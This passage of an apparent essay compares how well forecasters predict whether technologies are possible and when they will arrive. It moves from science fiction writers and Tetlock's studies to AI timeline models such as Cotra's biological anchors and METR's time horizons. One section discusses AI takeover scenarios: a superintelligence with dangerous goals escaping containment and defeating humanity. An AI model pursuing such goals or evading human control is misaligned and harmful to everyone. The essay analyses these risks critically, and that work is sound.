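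None of these scores counts technologies the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it didn't foresee as from one it expected and never got.

### Three science fiction writers

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at prediction if they aren't chosen for having become famous for being right. In response, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Arb used only their non-fiction, since people read these writers for their stories. Its staff searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction they found correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

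They also separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would affect the economy or culture. The table leaves out ambiguous cases and predictions for less than thirty years ahead. The third column is the first minus the second.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Effects on economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
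| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did better on what technology could do than on what would follow from it. This is better evidence for Licklider's distinction between what people can do and what they will do than for one between "whether" and "when", because most of the predictions had no date. Arb usually gave these a deadline based on the average number of years in the same author's dated predictions, so some may have been marked wrong for missing a deadline the writer never set.

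Karnofsky considers the three writers collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read books. He found Clarke's correct predictions less surprising and thought Heinlein's record was bad, with only one of 17 difficult predictions correct.

Karnofsky wants to know whether forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention, and a record of about half right is good enough for that purpose. Another reader could conclude from the same record that no single prediction was worth acting on. The choice of authors may also have raised the scores, because, as one commenter suggested, writers whose predictions soon looked ridiculous would have been less likely to remain famous.

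### Did Heinlein predict space travel?

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this prediction as incorrect. When Karnofsky (2022) posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader called simon objected that Heinlein had made the prediction eight years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Read literally, the prediction was clearly correct, since the first person reached space in 1961, 12 years after he wrote it.

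Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein meant travel for large numbers of people. The lines before the prediction describe an old woman with a bad heart who retires to the Moon. If he did mean mass travel, the prediction was wrong in 1999 and is still wrong in 2026, after 77 years, which is more than one and a half times the longest wait he allowed. Simon found a copy of the book and agreed that the context suggested mass travel, although Heinlein could have claimed that he literally meant any space travel. Under the scoring rule used for the earlier cases, the prediction counts as "undecided".

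The two disagreed in the opposite direction about aircraft, so neither was consistently strict or lenient. Heinlein had predicted that a "multiple electronic 'brain'" would control all aircraft through a radar net covering the continent. Arb marked this correct, partly because of autopilots. Simon thought it was plainly wrong, since no central computer flies the planes, and the data collector changed the rating to "ambiguous".

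How judges score ambiguous predictions can change a forecaster's record. Asimov had 23 hits, 29 misses and 14 ambiguous predictions. Counting all the ambiguous ones as misses gives him a score of 35%, while counting them all as hits gives him 56%.

Ray Kurzweil's scores differ much more. Karnofsky cites a project in which about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The critic who gave Kurzweil 7% used a different list of predictions and a stricter reading, and gave similarly low scores to other well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those with enough clear predictions to score, got 10%. The critic took these names from a Wikipedia list that wasn't chosen to make a point, so biased selection is unlikely to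 explain such low scores.

### What a score leaves out

Open Philanthropy found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts, even when judges agree. A high score is impressive only if the forecasts were hard, since anyone can get a perfect record by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Difficulty is hard to judge because researchers rarely know what an ordinary educated person, or someone extending the existing trend, would have said at the time.

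Forecasters often had little reason to be careful, since even the best-known long-range studies included no plan to check the results. Researchers also seldom assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a method may look good because better forecasters chose it or because forecasters used it on easier questions. Sometimes the facts needed to check a forecast are missing. One 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the checkers found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

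### How fast does accuracy fall?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on precise political and economic questions. In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces from his 2005 book, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for questions one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. People often cite his work as showing that expert forecasts are close to chance after five years, but these scores show a smaller decline.

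In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the time span grew, and it fell faster where expertise had given no advantage on the shorter-range questions.

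Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think. They also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. The study is therefore better evidence that useful 25-year forecasts are possible than that they are common. Fye found that technology forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they were made. Mullins, who looked only at forecasts of ten years or more and included subjects besides technology, found no significant difference between shorter and longer ones.

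### Is "whether" easier because it has no deadline?

Tetlock's forecasters had to say how likely an event was within 5, 10 and 25 years. If the chance of an event is *f* each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Take again a machine that needs one more idea, with a 2% chance each year that somebody has it:

| Deadline | Chance that the machine exists |
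|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% |
| 25 years | 40% |
| 50 years | 64% |
| 100 years | 87% |
| 200 years | 98% |

A forecaster who says only that people will build it is almost certain to be right in the end. Now suppose that the forecaster knows the 2% figure exactly and has to name a date under the 30% rule. The best choice is about 51 years away, which allows any date from about 36 to 66 years. The chance of success is

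0.98³⁶ − 0.98⁶⁶ ≈ 22%

Even with perfect knowledge of the odds, the same person would be right about "whether" nearly every time but about "when" only about one time in five. A large gap between the two scores therefore doesn't prove that forecasters reason badly about dates. Fye's 14% for long-term forecasts also looks less bad against a ceiling of 22%, although dates should be easier to predict for machines that depend on a steady trend.

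It can be hard to predict whether a technology will ever be built. The calculation assumes that the machine is possible, and if it isn't, waiting longer won't make the forecast right. A 1967 forecast called human hibernation "very likely", and nobody has achieved it in the almost sixty years since. Correctly identifying the impossible machines takes skill, even if the forecaster gives no dates.

The collections support the claim that informed people can name many technologies that later exist, and that their long-range dates usually miss by more than 30% of the wait. Predicting whether a technology will arrive has the advantage of no deadline, and the collections don't show that forecasters would still do better at it than at predicting when if that advantage were removed. To test that, researchers would need to give forecasters a list of machines, including some that may never work, and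 ask how likely each is to appear within several fixed periods. They could then compare the answers with those of people who knew only how often earlier machines of the same kind had appeared.

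## Do conceptual arguments support possibility better than timing?

Track records can't settle whether people judge possibility better than dates, so another approach is to compare the arguments themselves. An argument from known laws or a careful design can be good evidence that a machine is possible, but it is usually almost no help in predicting the year. Even as evidence of possibility, such arguments are less reliable than the famous successes suggest, and they can't show that anyone will build the machine.

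### Leonardo's bearings and his wings

Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that physical law limits what anyone can build, and that those limits don't change with budgets or fashions. Within them, an engineer doesn't need to understand everything about a machine to be confident that it will work. Someone who doesn't know whether a bridge will have to carry 50 tonnes or 80 can design it for 120, because the extra steel makes up for not knowing the exact load.

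Scientists can't predict discoveries the way they can predict what a device will be able to do. Drexler's example was the Voyager spacecraft. Scientists understood optics, so they could predict how sharp its pictures of Saturn's rings would be while the cameras were still drawings, but they could not predict what the pictures would show.

In his notebooks, Leonardo da Vinci drew bearings that work, because he understood simple mechanical parts well enough. But his flying machines failed because nobody in his time knew how air lifts a wing. He was still right that flight was possible, since birds could fly. Birds were an *existence proof*, an example that shows something can be done but doesn't explain how.

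An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not when people will build it. Birds had been flying for about 150 million years, so the evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible was as good in 1500 as in 1900. Someone who knew only that birds fly could not have said which of those years was close to the first aeroplane. Arguments from physical law have the same weakness, because the laws were the same in both years.

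Drexler thought that when a technology arrived depended on funding, undiscovered tricks and details nobody had worked out. A forecaster can allow for these only by making the date later. Wells did this with the aeroplane, and his date was right but too late to be much use.

### One workable design, or every step on the way

A claim that a technology is possible is correct if at least one design works. If engineers have four independent designs, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. To predict a date, a forecaster needs to know how long every step will take on the path people actually follow, and a delay in one step delays all the later ones.

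Suppose a machine needs five successive steps, each equally likely to take 2, 5 or 20 years. The average step takes 9 years, so the average total is 45. But the total can range from 10 to 100 years, depending mostly on how many steps take 20 years.

| Steps that take 20 years | Total wait | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 25 years | 13% |
| One | 28 to 40 years | 33% |
| Two | 46 to 55 years | 33% |
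| Three | 64 to 70 years | 16% |
| Four or five | 82 to 100 years | 5% |

A forecaster who knew these odds could be certain that the machine would exist within a century, but a forecast of 45 years would meet the 30% rule from the scored collections only 56% of the time. Real forecasters are worse off because they seldom know the odds or even the number of steps.

The same arithmetic can weaken a claim that a machine is possible. If a design has five untested parts, each 90% likely to work, the chance that they all work is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A possibility claim is therefore strongest when there are several ways to build the machine, or one way that uses only tested parts.

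Predicted dates can be accurate when very few steps remain. Bell Labs' engineers correctly predicted when Picturephone service would start because they already had a working machine and only had to manufacture and install it.

### Popper and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to distrust dates. He was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of history. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. It begins:

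1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre credits him with an illustration in which someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

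MacIntyre applies this only to *radically* new concepts. A flying machine isn't one, because anybody who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. The same is true of most of the machines discussed so far. Turing could describe a computer that talks like a person, and Bush a desk that links documents, because their readers already knew about talking and filing. Neither had to know the ideas that would eventually make the machines work, but without knowing them, they could not know when someone would think of them.

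Missing tools can delay an invention, as missing ideas can. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the anthropologist David Anthony thinks carpentry probably delayed the real wheel until about 3500 BC. An inventor had to cut closely fitting holes and axles, and cast copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. If Anthony is right, a Stone Age forecaster with a perfect description of the wheel would still have been thousands of years too early. Even a forecaster who knew chisels were needed would have had to wait about 500 years after they became common.

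MacIntyre adds other sources of unpredictability, including decisions people have not yet made, rivals who hide their plans, and accidents. All of these have affected dates in this history. The American government chose to build an atomic bomb before a power station, DeepMind kept its first victory over a professional Go player secret for months, and Rosenblatt, the best-known advocate of neural networks, drowned.

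Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper makes his argument true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know now, then they can't know it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor can't prove that students will fail some questions by pointing out that they don't know the answers they don't know. The article also notes that people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set.

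This is a fair criticism of Popper's logic, and Popper himself accepted that his short defence of the second step was not a proof. But it does little to show that dates can be predicted. Mises Wire accepts that people will probably discover many things that nobody expects, which is enough to make a date uncertain whether or not logic requires it. The people who foresaw television, for example, were right about the machine but lacked the knowledge needed to predict when it would arrive.

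Popper also ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome, so his argument doesn't apply to a machine that needs no new knowledge. It also doesn't rule out estimating how often discoveries of a certain kind occur, provided there are enough earlier cases to count.

### Is everything lawful achievable?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch made perhaps the strongest general claim about possibility, that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He argued that if the laws allowed a machine that no amount of knowledge would let anyone build, this would be a regularity in nature and would need an explanation. That explanation would itself be a law of nature forbidding the machine, which contradicts the assumption that the laws allow it.

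If Deutsch is right, Drexler's method is sound, because an engineer who has shown that a design violates no relevant law has shown that it is achievable. A critic could reply that some lasting failures might come from bad luck or scarce resources rather than from a law of nature.

The condition "given the right knowledge" also sets no limit on how long that knowledge takes to acquire, so a machine ten years away and one ten thousand years away both count as achievable. Deutsch agrees with Popper that nobody can foresee the content of new knowledge, and he calls attempts to do so prophecy. His principle therefore supports a very large number of claims about what is possible, but none about when it will happen.

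### Why possibility claims look better than they are

Building a machine proves that it was possible, but a delay in building it never proves that it is impossible. Suppose people in 1900 claimed that 40 different machines could be built, and half the claims were true. If engineers had built 12 of the machines by 2000, a historian would find 12 claims confirmed, 28 undecided and none refuted. Leaving out the undecided claims would make the record look perfect, even though half the original claims were false.

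Impossibility claims have the opposite problem. One machine can refute them, as language models refuted Bar-Hillel's claim about translation, but no amount of waiting can confirm them. Another year without a perpetual motion machine, for example, does not confirm that one is impossible.

Taleb (2012), in *The future will not be cool*, complains that almost everything people imagined about the future never took place, apart from a few overused anecdotes such as Hero of Alexandria's steam engine and Leonardo's assault vehicle. That is too strong, since judges have marked a third to a half of the predictions on some long lists as correct. He also says old forecasts missed the internet completely, although Wells, one of the writers he names, proposed a shared world memory in 1938. But he is right that people remember the successes.

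Vague claims are also easy to get right. A writer who said in 1640 that people would fly took little risk, because any kind of flight would count, and a balloon flight did in 1783. Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, is also credited with predicting aeroplanes. MacIntyre distinguishes this kind of foretelling from prediction on rational grounds, and only successful predictions of the second kind support conceptual arguments.

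A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. John Wilkins compared his flying chariot to a ship, but wings don't support weight the way hulls do. A bird enlarged to twice its length would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area. Each unit of wing area would have to carry twice the load, so the bird would have to fly about 1.4 times as fast and would need about 8 × 1.4 ≈ 11 times the power. Wilkins was right that a flying chariot could be built, but he didn't have the science to show it. Weaver was also right that computers could translate, although his comparison of translation with code-breaking was fallacious.

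### Hanson's criticism of Drexler

A possible machine may go unbuilt because it is too expensive or because nobody wants it enough. Babbage's Analytical Engine may have been possible in 1850, but nobody paid for one. The economist Robin Hanson criticised Drexler on similar grounds on his blog, Overcoming Bias, 27 years after *Engines of Creation* appeared. He agrees that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond anything people can do now, but objects that this is little guide to how fast they will get there. He argues that technology could improve at its current rate for a few more centuries before reaching the limits Drexler describes, or slow down tenfold and keep improving for thousands of years.

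Hanson warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". He quotes passages in which Drexler expects a transformation "at Internet speeds", and finds no argument for this except that people who already had the technology could make things very quickly. He points out that jets can now circle the world quickly, but that didn't mean the first country with any industry could take over the world.

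He then offers his own guess that people had come 10% to 30% of the way in those 27 years, and had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace his figures give somewhat less:

- 30% of the way: 27 ÷ 0.3 − 27 = 63 years left
- 10% of the way: 27 ÷ 0.1 − 27 = 243 years left

The range is wide because it is unclear how much of the necessary progress people have already made, and an argument that the technology is possible gives no way to measure this. One reader replied that a century or two sounded right if human minds did all the work, but that machine intelligence could make it much quicker. If so, when nanotechnology arrives also depends on when AI does.

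Drexler has been careful about dates elsewhere. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014) reports a talk in which he warned policymakers not to rely on these technologies to solve climate change, because the time needed to reach them "is unknown". Hanson's criticism therefore applies more to Drexler's passages about speed than to exploratory engineering itself, which Drexler never presented as a way to predict dates.

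### Chalmers's "within centuries"

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) analyses Good's idea that a machine more intelligent than people could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He divides the prediction into three steps: AI at least as intelligent as an average person before long, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person soon after, and then *superintelligence*, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He makes an exception for *defeaters*, meaning disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

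He gives two main arguments for human-level AI:

- *Emulation.* The brain is a machine. People will be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce human behaviour, and anything that behaves in this way counts as AI.
- *Evolution.* Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. People can use their intelligence, so they should be able to produce AI much faster.

Both treat the brain as an existence proof, as birds were for flight, and make a strong case for possibility. Chalmers admits that a critic could deny that the brain is wholly mechanical, or say that evolution needed enormous luck, but he finds neither reply very plausible.

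The arguments give much weaker support for timing than for possibility. In the emulation argument, "before long" appears in brackets in one premise and again in the conclusion. The only support for it is that science keeps getting better at simulating biological machines and has met no obvious limit. In the evolution argument, "much faster" has to mean a very large difference in speed. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, so people working a million times as fast as evolution would still need about 600 years.

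Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means "within centuries". He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades (before 2040), but thinks it more likely than not before 2100. These more precise estimates don't follow from either argument. He had other reasons for caution, including his view that nobody had come close to finding the right software. He also thought the failure of many reasonable-looking predictions about AI should make people reconsider their beliefs.

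Chalmers's "within centuries" is easy to misread because it sets only a latest date and doesn't exclude next year. Prinz (2013) took him to mean that superintelligence may be likely but is not coming in our lifetimes. In *When Is "Soon"?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson contrasts the phrase with a scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky's in which a machine in a basement becomes powerful enough to take over the world in a weekend. Chalmers kept the phrase when he replied to 26 commentaries on his article.

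The step to superintelligence is harder to defend even as a possibility claim, because it has no existence proof. It depends on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. He considers how this might fail if one generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next gains only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person. Researchers would have to find out by experiment whether the gains shrink, and how quickly.

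### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are far more confident about the outcome of superintelligence than about its date. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. They claim to know that dangerous AI would be lethal, but not exactly when it will arrive. They point out that when Leo Szilard warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have added that the first would be ready to test in six years.

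They also cite forecasts from Metaculus, where the community's date for "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 a year later. The brain was an existence proof throughout, so the forecasters must have been responding to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares add that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. They are right, because an argument that only shows AI is possible supports neither an early date nor a late one.

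Their easy call goes well beyond saying that superintelligence is possible. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasons for expecting people to build it at some point. Nothing in physics forbids it, companies plan to build it and expect to profit, and AI may speed up AI research. Only the point about physics concerns possibility. The book's main claim goes further, predicting that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

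Jakub Kraus replies that this depends on how hard it is to give such a system acceptable goals, whether a system with bad goals would defeat humanity, and what people do before anyone builds it. Engineers can stop training, run tests and make changes, which evolution could not do when it shaped human desires. Laboratories could tighten their security, and early disasters might alarm governments into acting.

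Suppose someone builds a superintelligence. A reader gives an 80% chance that it has dangerous goals, an 80% chance that, if so, nothing people did beforehand contains it, and an 80% chance that it then wins. The chance of catastrophe is 0.8³, or about 51%. Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%. The three chances would have to average about 99.8% to reach that figure, even if someone were certain to build a superintelligence in the journalist's lifetime.

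Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one of these high figures by comparing the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, where anyone could predict the loser without knowing how the battle would go. The comparison gives good reason to think people can sometimes predict an outcome without the details, but applying it to this conflict assumes that the machine would fight and that its advantage would be that large.

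The date also affects the outcome. If superintelligence arrives in three years, its builders will probably be using something like current methods, as the book's claim requires. If it takes fifty, they may understand much more. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradual research will be enough, because a method tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system that can. Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp division between the two kinds of system.

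## What can support a date for advanced AI?

The brain is an existence proof for human-level intelligence, but it gives no date. To get one, forecasters usually measure something that keeps improving and extend it to the level they think is enough. This is a *trend-and-threshold forecast*. If the measure doubles at a steady rate,

date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The number of doublings a program still needs is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the required score and its current score. Suppose a program scores 10, its score doubles every two years, and a job needs a score of 80. The score must rise eightfold, which takes three doublings, or six years. If the doubling time is really four years, the wait becomes twelve years. If the doubling time is two years but the job really needs a score of 800, the program needs about 3.3 more doublings, which add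 between six and seven years.

### Where the method has worked

Chess suited this method because programs and people have ratings on the same scale. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extended the rise in programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997. Herbert Simon had no such trend to extend when he made his prediction in 1957, and he was wrong by 30 years.

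Costs are another good subject for forecasting. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) collected cost records for 62 technologies, made forecasts from the early years of each record and checked them against the later years. Two simple rules did well. One assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the other that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared such rules with experts' forecasts of energy costs. The rules came closer than the experts to the actual costs in 2019, although both mostly predicted too small a fall.

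These results support extending a trend, but the threshold in each case was easy to find. The chess champion had a rating and coal power had a price, so both thresholds were in the same units as the trends. Nobody knows what score on any measure amounts to human-level AI.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec took his threshold from the brain. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he reasoned from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job he could best compare with a computer's:

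1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s, and he was roughly right about the hardware. By 2022 a graphics card for home computers could do about 80 trillion calculations a second, although these are not quite the same as the instructions he counted. But the fastest supercomputers had passed 100 trillion calculations a second in 2005, and nobody had a program that made one of them as intelligent as a person.

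He had assumed that programs would improve as fast as researchers got better hardware. His threshold also covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, but most of the computing that goes into a modern AI system is used earlier, to train it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to *train* an AI system able to transform the world. Her unit was the FLOP, one arithmetical operation. The method had four steps:

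1. Estimate how many FLOP a second the brain's work is worth. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵.
2. Use several comparisons with biology, the *anchors*, to estimate the total needed for training.
3. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Estimate how fast the available computing will grow, allowing for better algorithms that get more from each FLOP, and work out the chance that it will be enough in each year.

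The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, this comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. The highest anchor is evolution, the computation done by every animal with neurons since the first ones appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives Cotra's figure as 10⁴¹ FLOP. The anchors in between are estimates of how much training a brain-sized network would need, depending on whether it must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

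Training GPT-3, the largest AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra's median date for advanced AI was in the early 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

### What went wrong with the 2050s?

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) traces most of the error to the assumed growth rate of *effective computing*, meaning computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, assumed it would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

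A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to the goal as about twelve factors of ten. At steady growth, the wait in years is 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth):

| Assumption | Growth per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Algorithms and computing corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

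Cotra's own date was later than the first row because she used a wide range of thresholds and expected growth in spending to slow.

Her estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match the 2012 ImageNet network had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then reduced the rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Later research found that algorithms improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where easy improvements remain. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

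When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs turns a poor forecast into one that looks good in 2026. But he is comparing the forecast with what people now expect, since advanced AI has not yet arrived. Under the scoring rule used for the earlier cases, neither 2030 nor the 2050s can be judged yet.

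A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, found a weakness in the threshold too, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, with a range from about 30 to 3,000. She based this partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet even at Cotra's slow rate of improvement, a factor of 1.3 a year, algorithms would become about 190 times more efficient in 20 years. An estimate that comes out the same in 2000, 2020 and 2040 can't be right in all three years, so it has the same defect as birds had as evidence for when the aeroplane would arrive.

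### Was the method itself at fault?

Another critic replied to Alexander that changing the inputs could not fix the method. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two or so, because some errors cancel, but it fails if one guess has nothing to do with the answer. Most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little bearing on how to train an AI. The critic distrusted the process that produced the other figures because it had included this one.

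Alexander's defence is that the high and low anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This shows that including the other anchors did little harm, but not that the remaining one is right. Even a severalfold error in an anchor moves the date only slightly, because the date depends on the logarithm of the compute required. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated an upper limit for the evolution anchor from the energy available to living things. Their limit was 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure, which brings the date forward by little more than a year at 3.6-fold annual growth.

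Eliezer Yudkowsky objected when the report came out that some new method would make its calculations irrelevant. Since 2024, models have improved by reasoning for longer before they answer, which makes them more capable without a larger training run. This partly supports both Yudkowsky and Alexander's critic, though Alexander considers the change too small to count. Yudkowsky was right, however, that 2050 was too late as a central estimate, and he reached that conclusion without a forecasting model.

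### From 16 hours to a year of work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task, most of them in software. They then fit a curve to each model's results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

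METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose that AI will transform research once it can do a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. The model's 80% horizon was only about four hours, so reaching 2,000 hours at 80% success would take about nine doublings.

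| Doubling time | Wait for 2,000 hours at 50% success | Wait at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 20 months | 26 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 49 months | 63 months |

Counting from March 2026, the dates run from November 2027 to June 2031. Requiring higher reliability would make them later still. If the same curve held throughout, a model with those two horizons would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take about ten minutes.

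The starting point is uncertain as well. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because few of them were long enough. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low.

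The trend may not continue at a constant speed. *metr time horizons now 10x year* attributes some of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a computer rewards correct answers. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was still a small share of their total spending. The post therefore predicted slower progress once that share became large, in 2026 or 2027.

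Equal multiples of time may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may have required little improvement in the systems for this reason.

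The choice of 2,000 hours is only a guess. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the level of an *Automated Coder*, at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast without any change in the trend. By August the group conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did.

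### Do the tasks stand for jobs?

METR's tasks need clear instructions and a result that someone can check, but much real work has neither. In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether the model was right.

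Results from inside the companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

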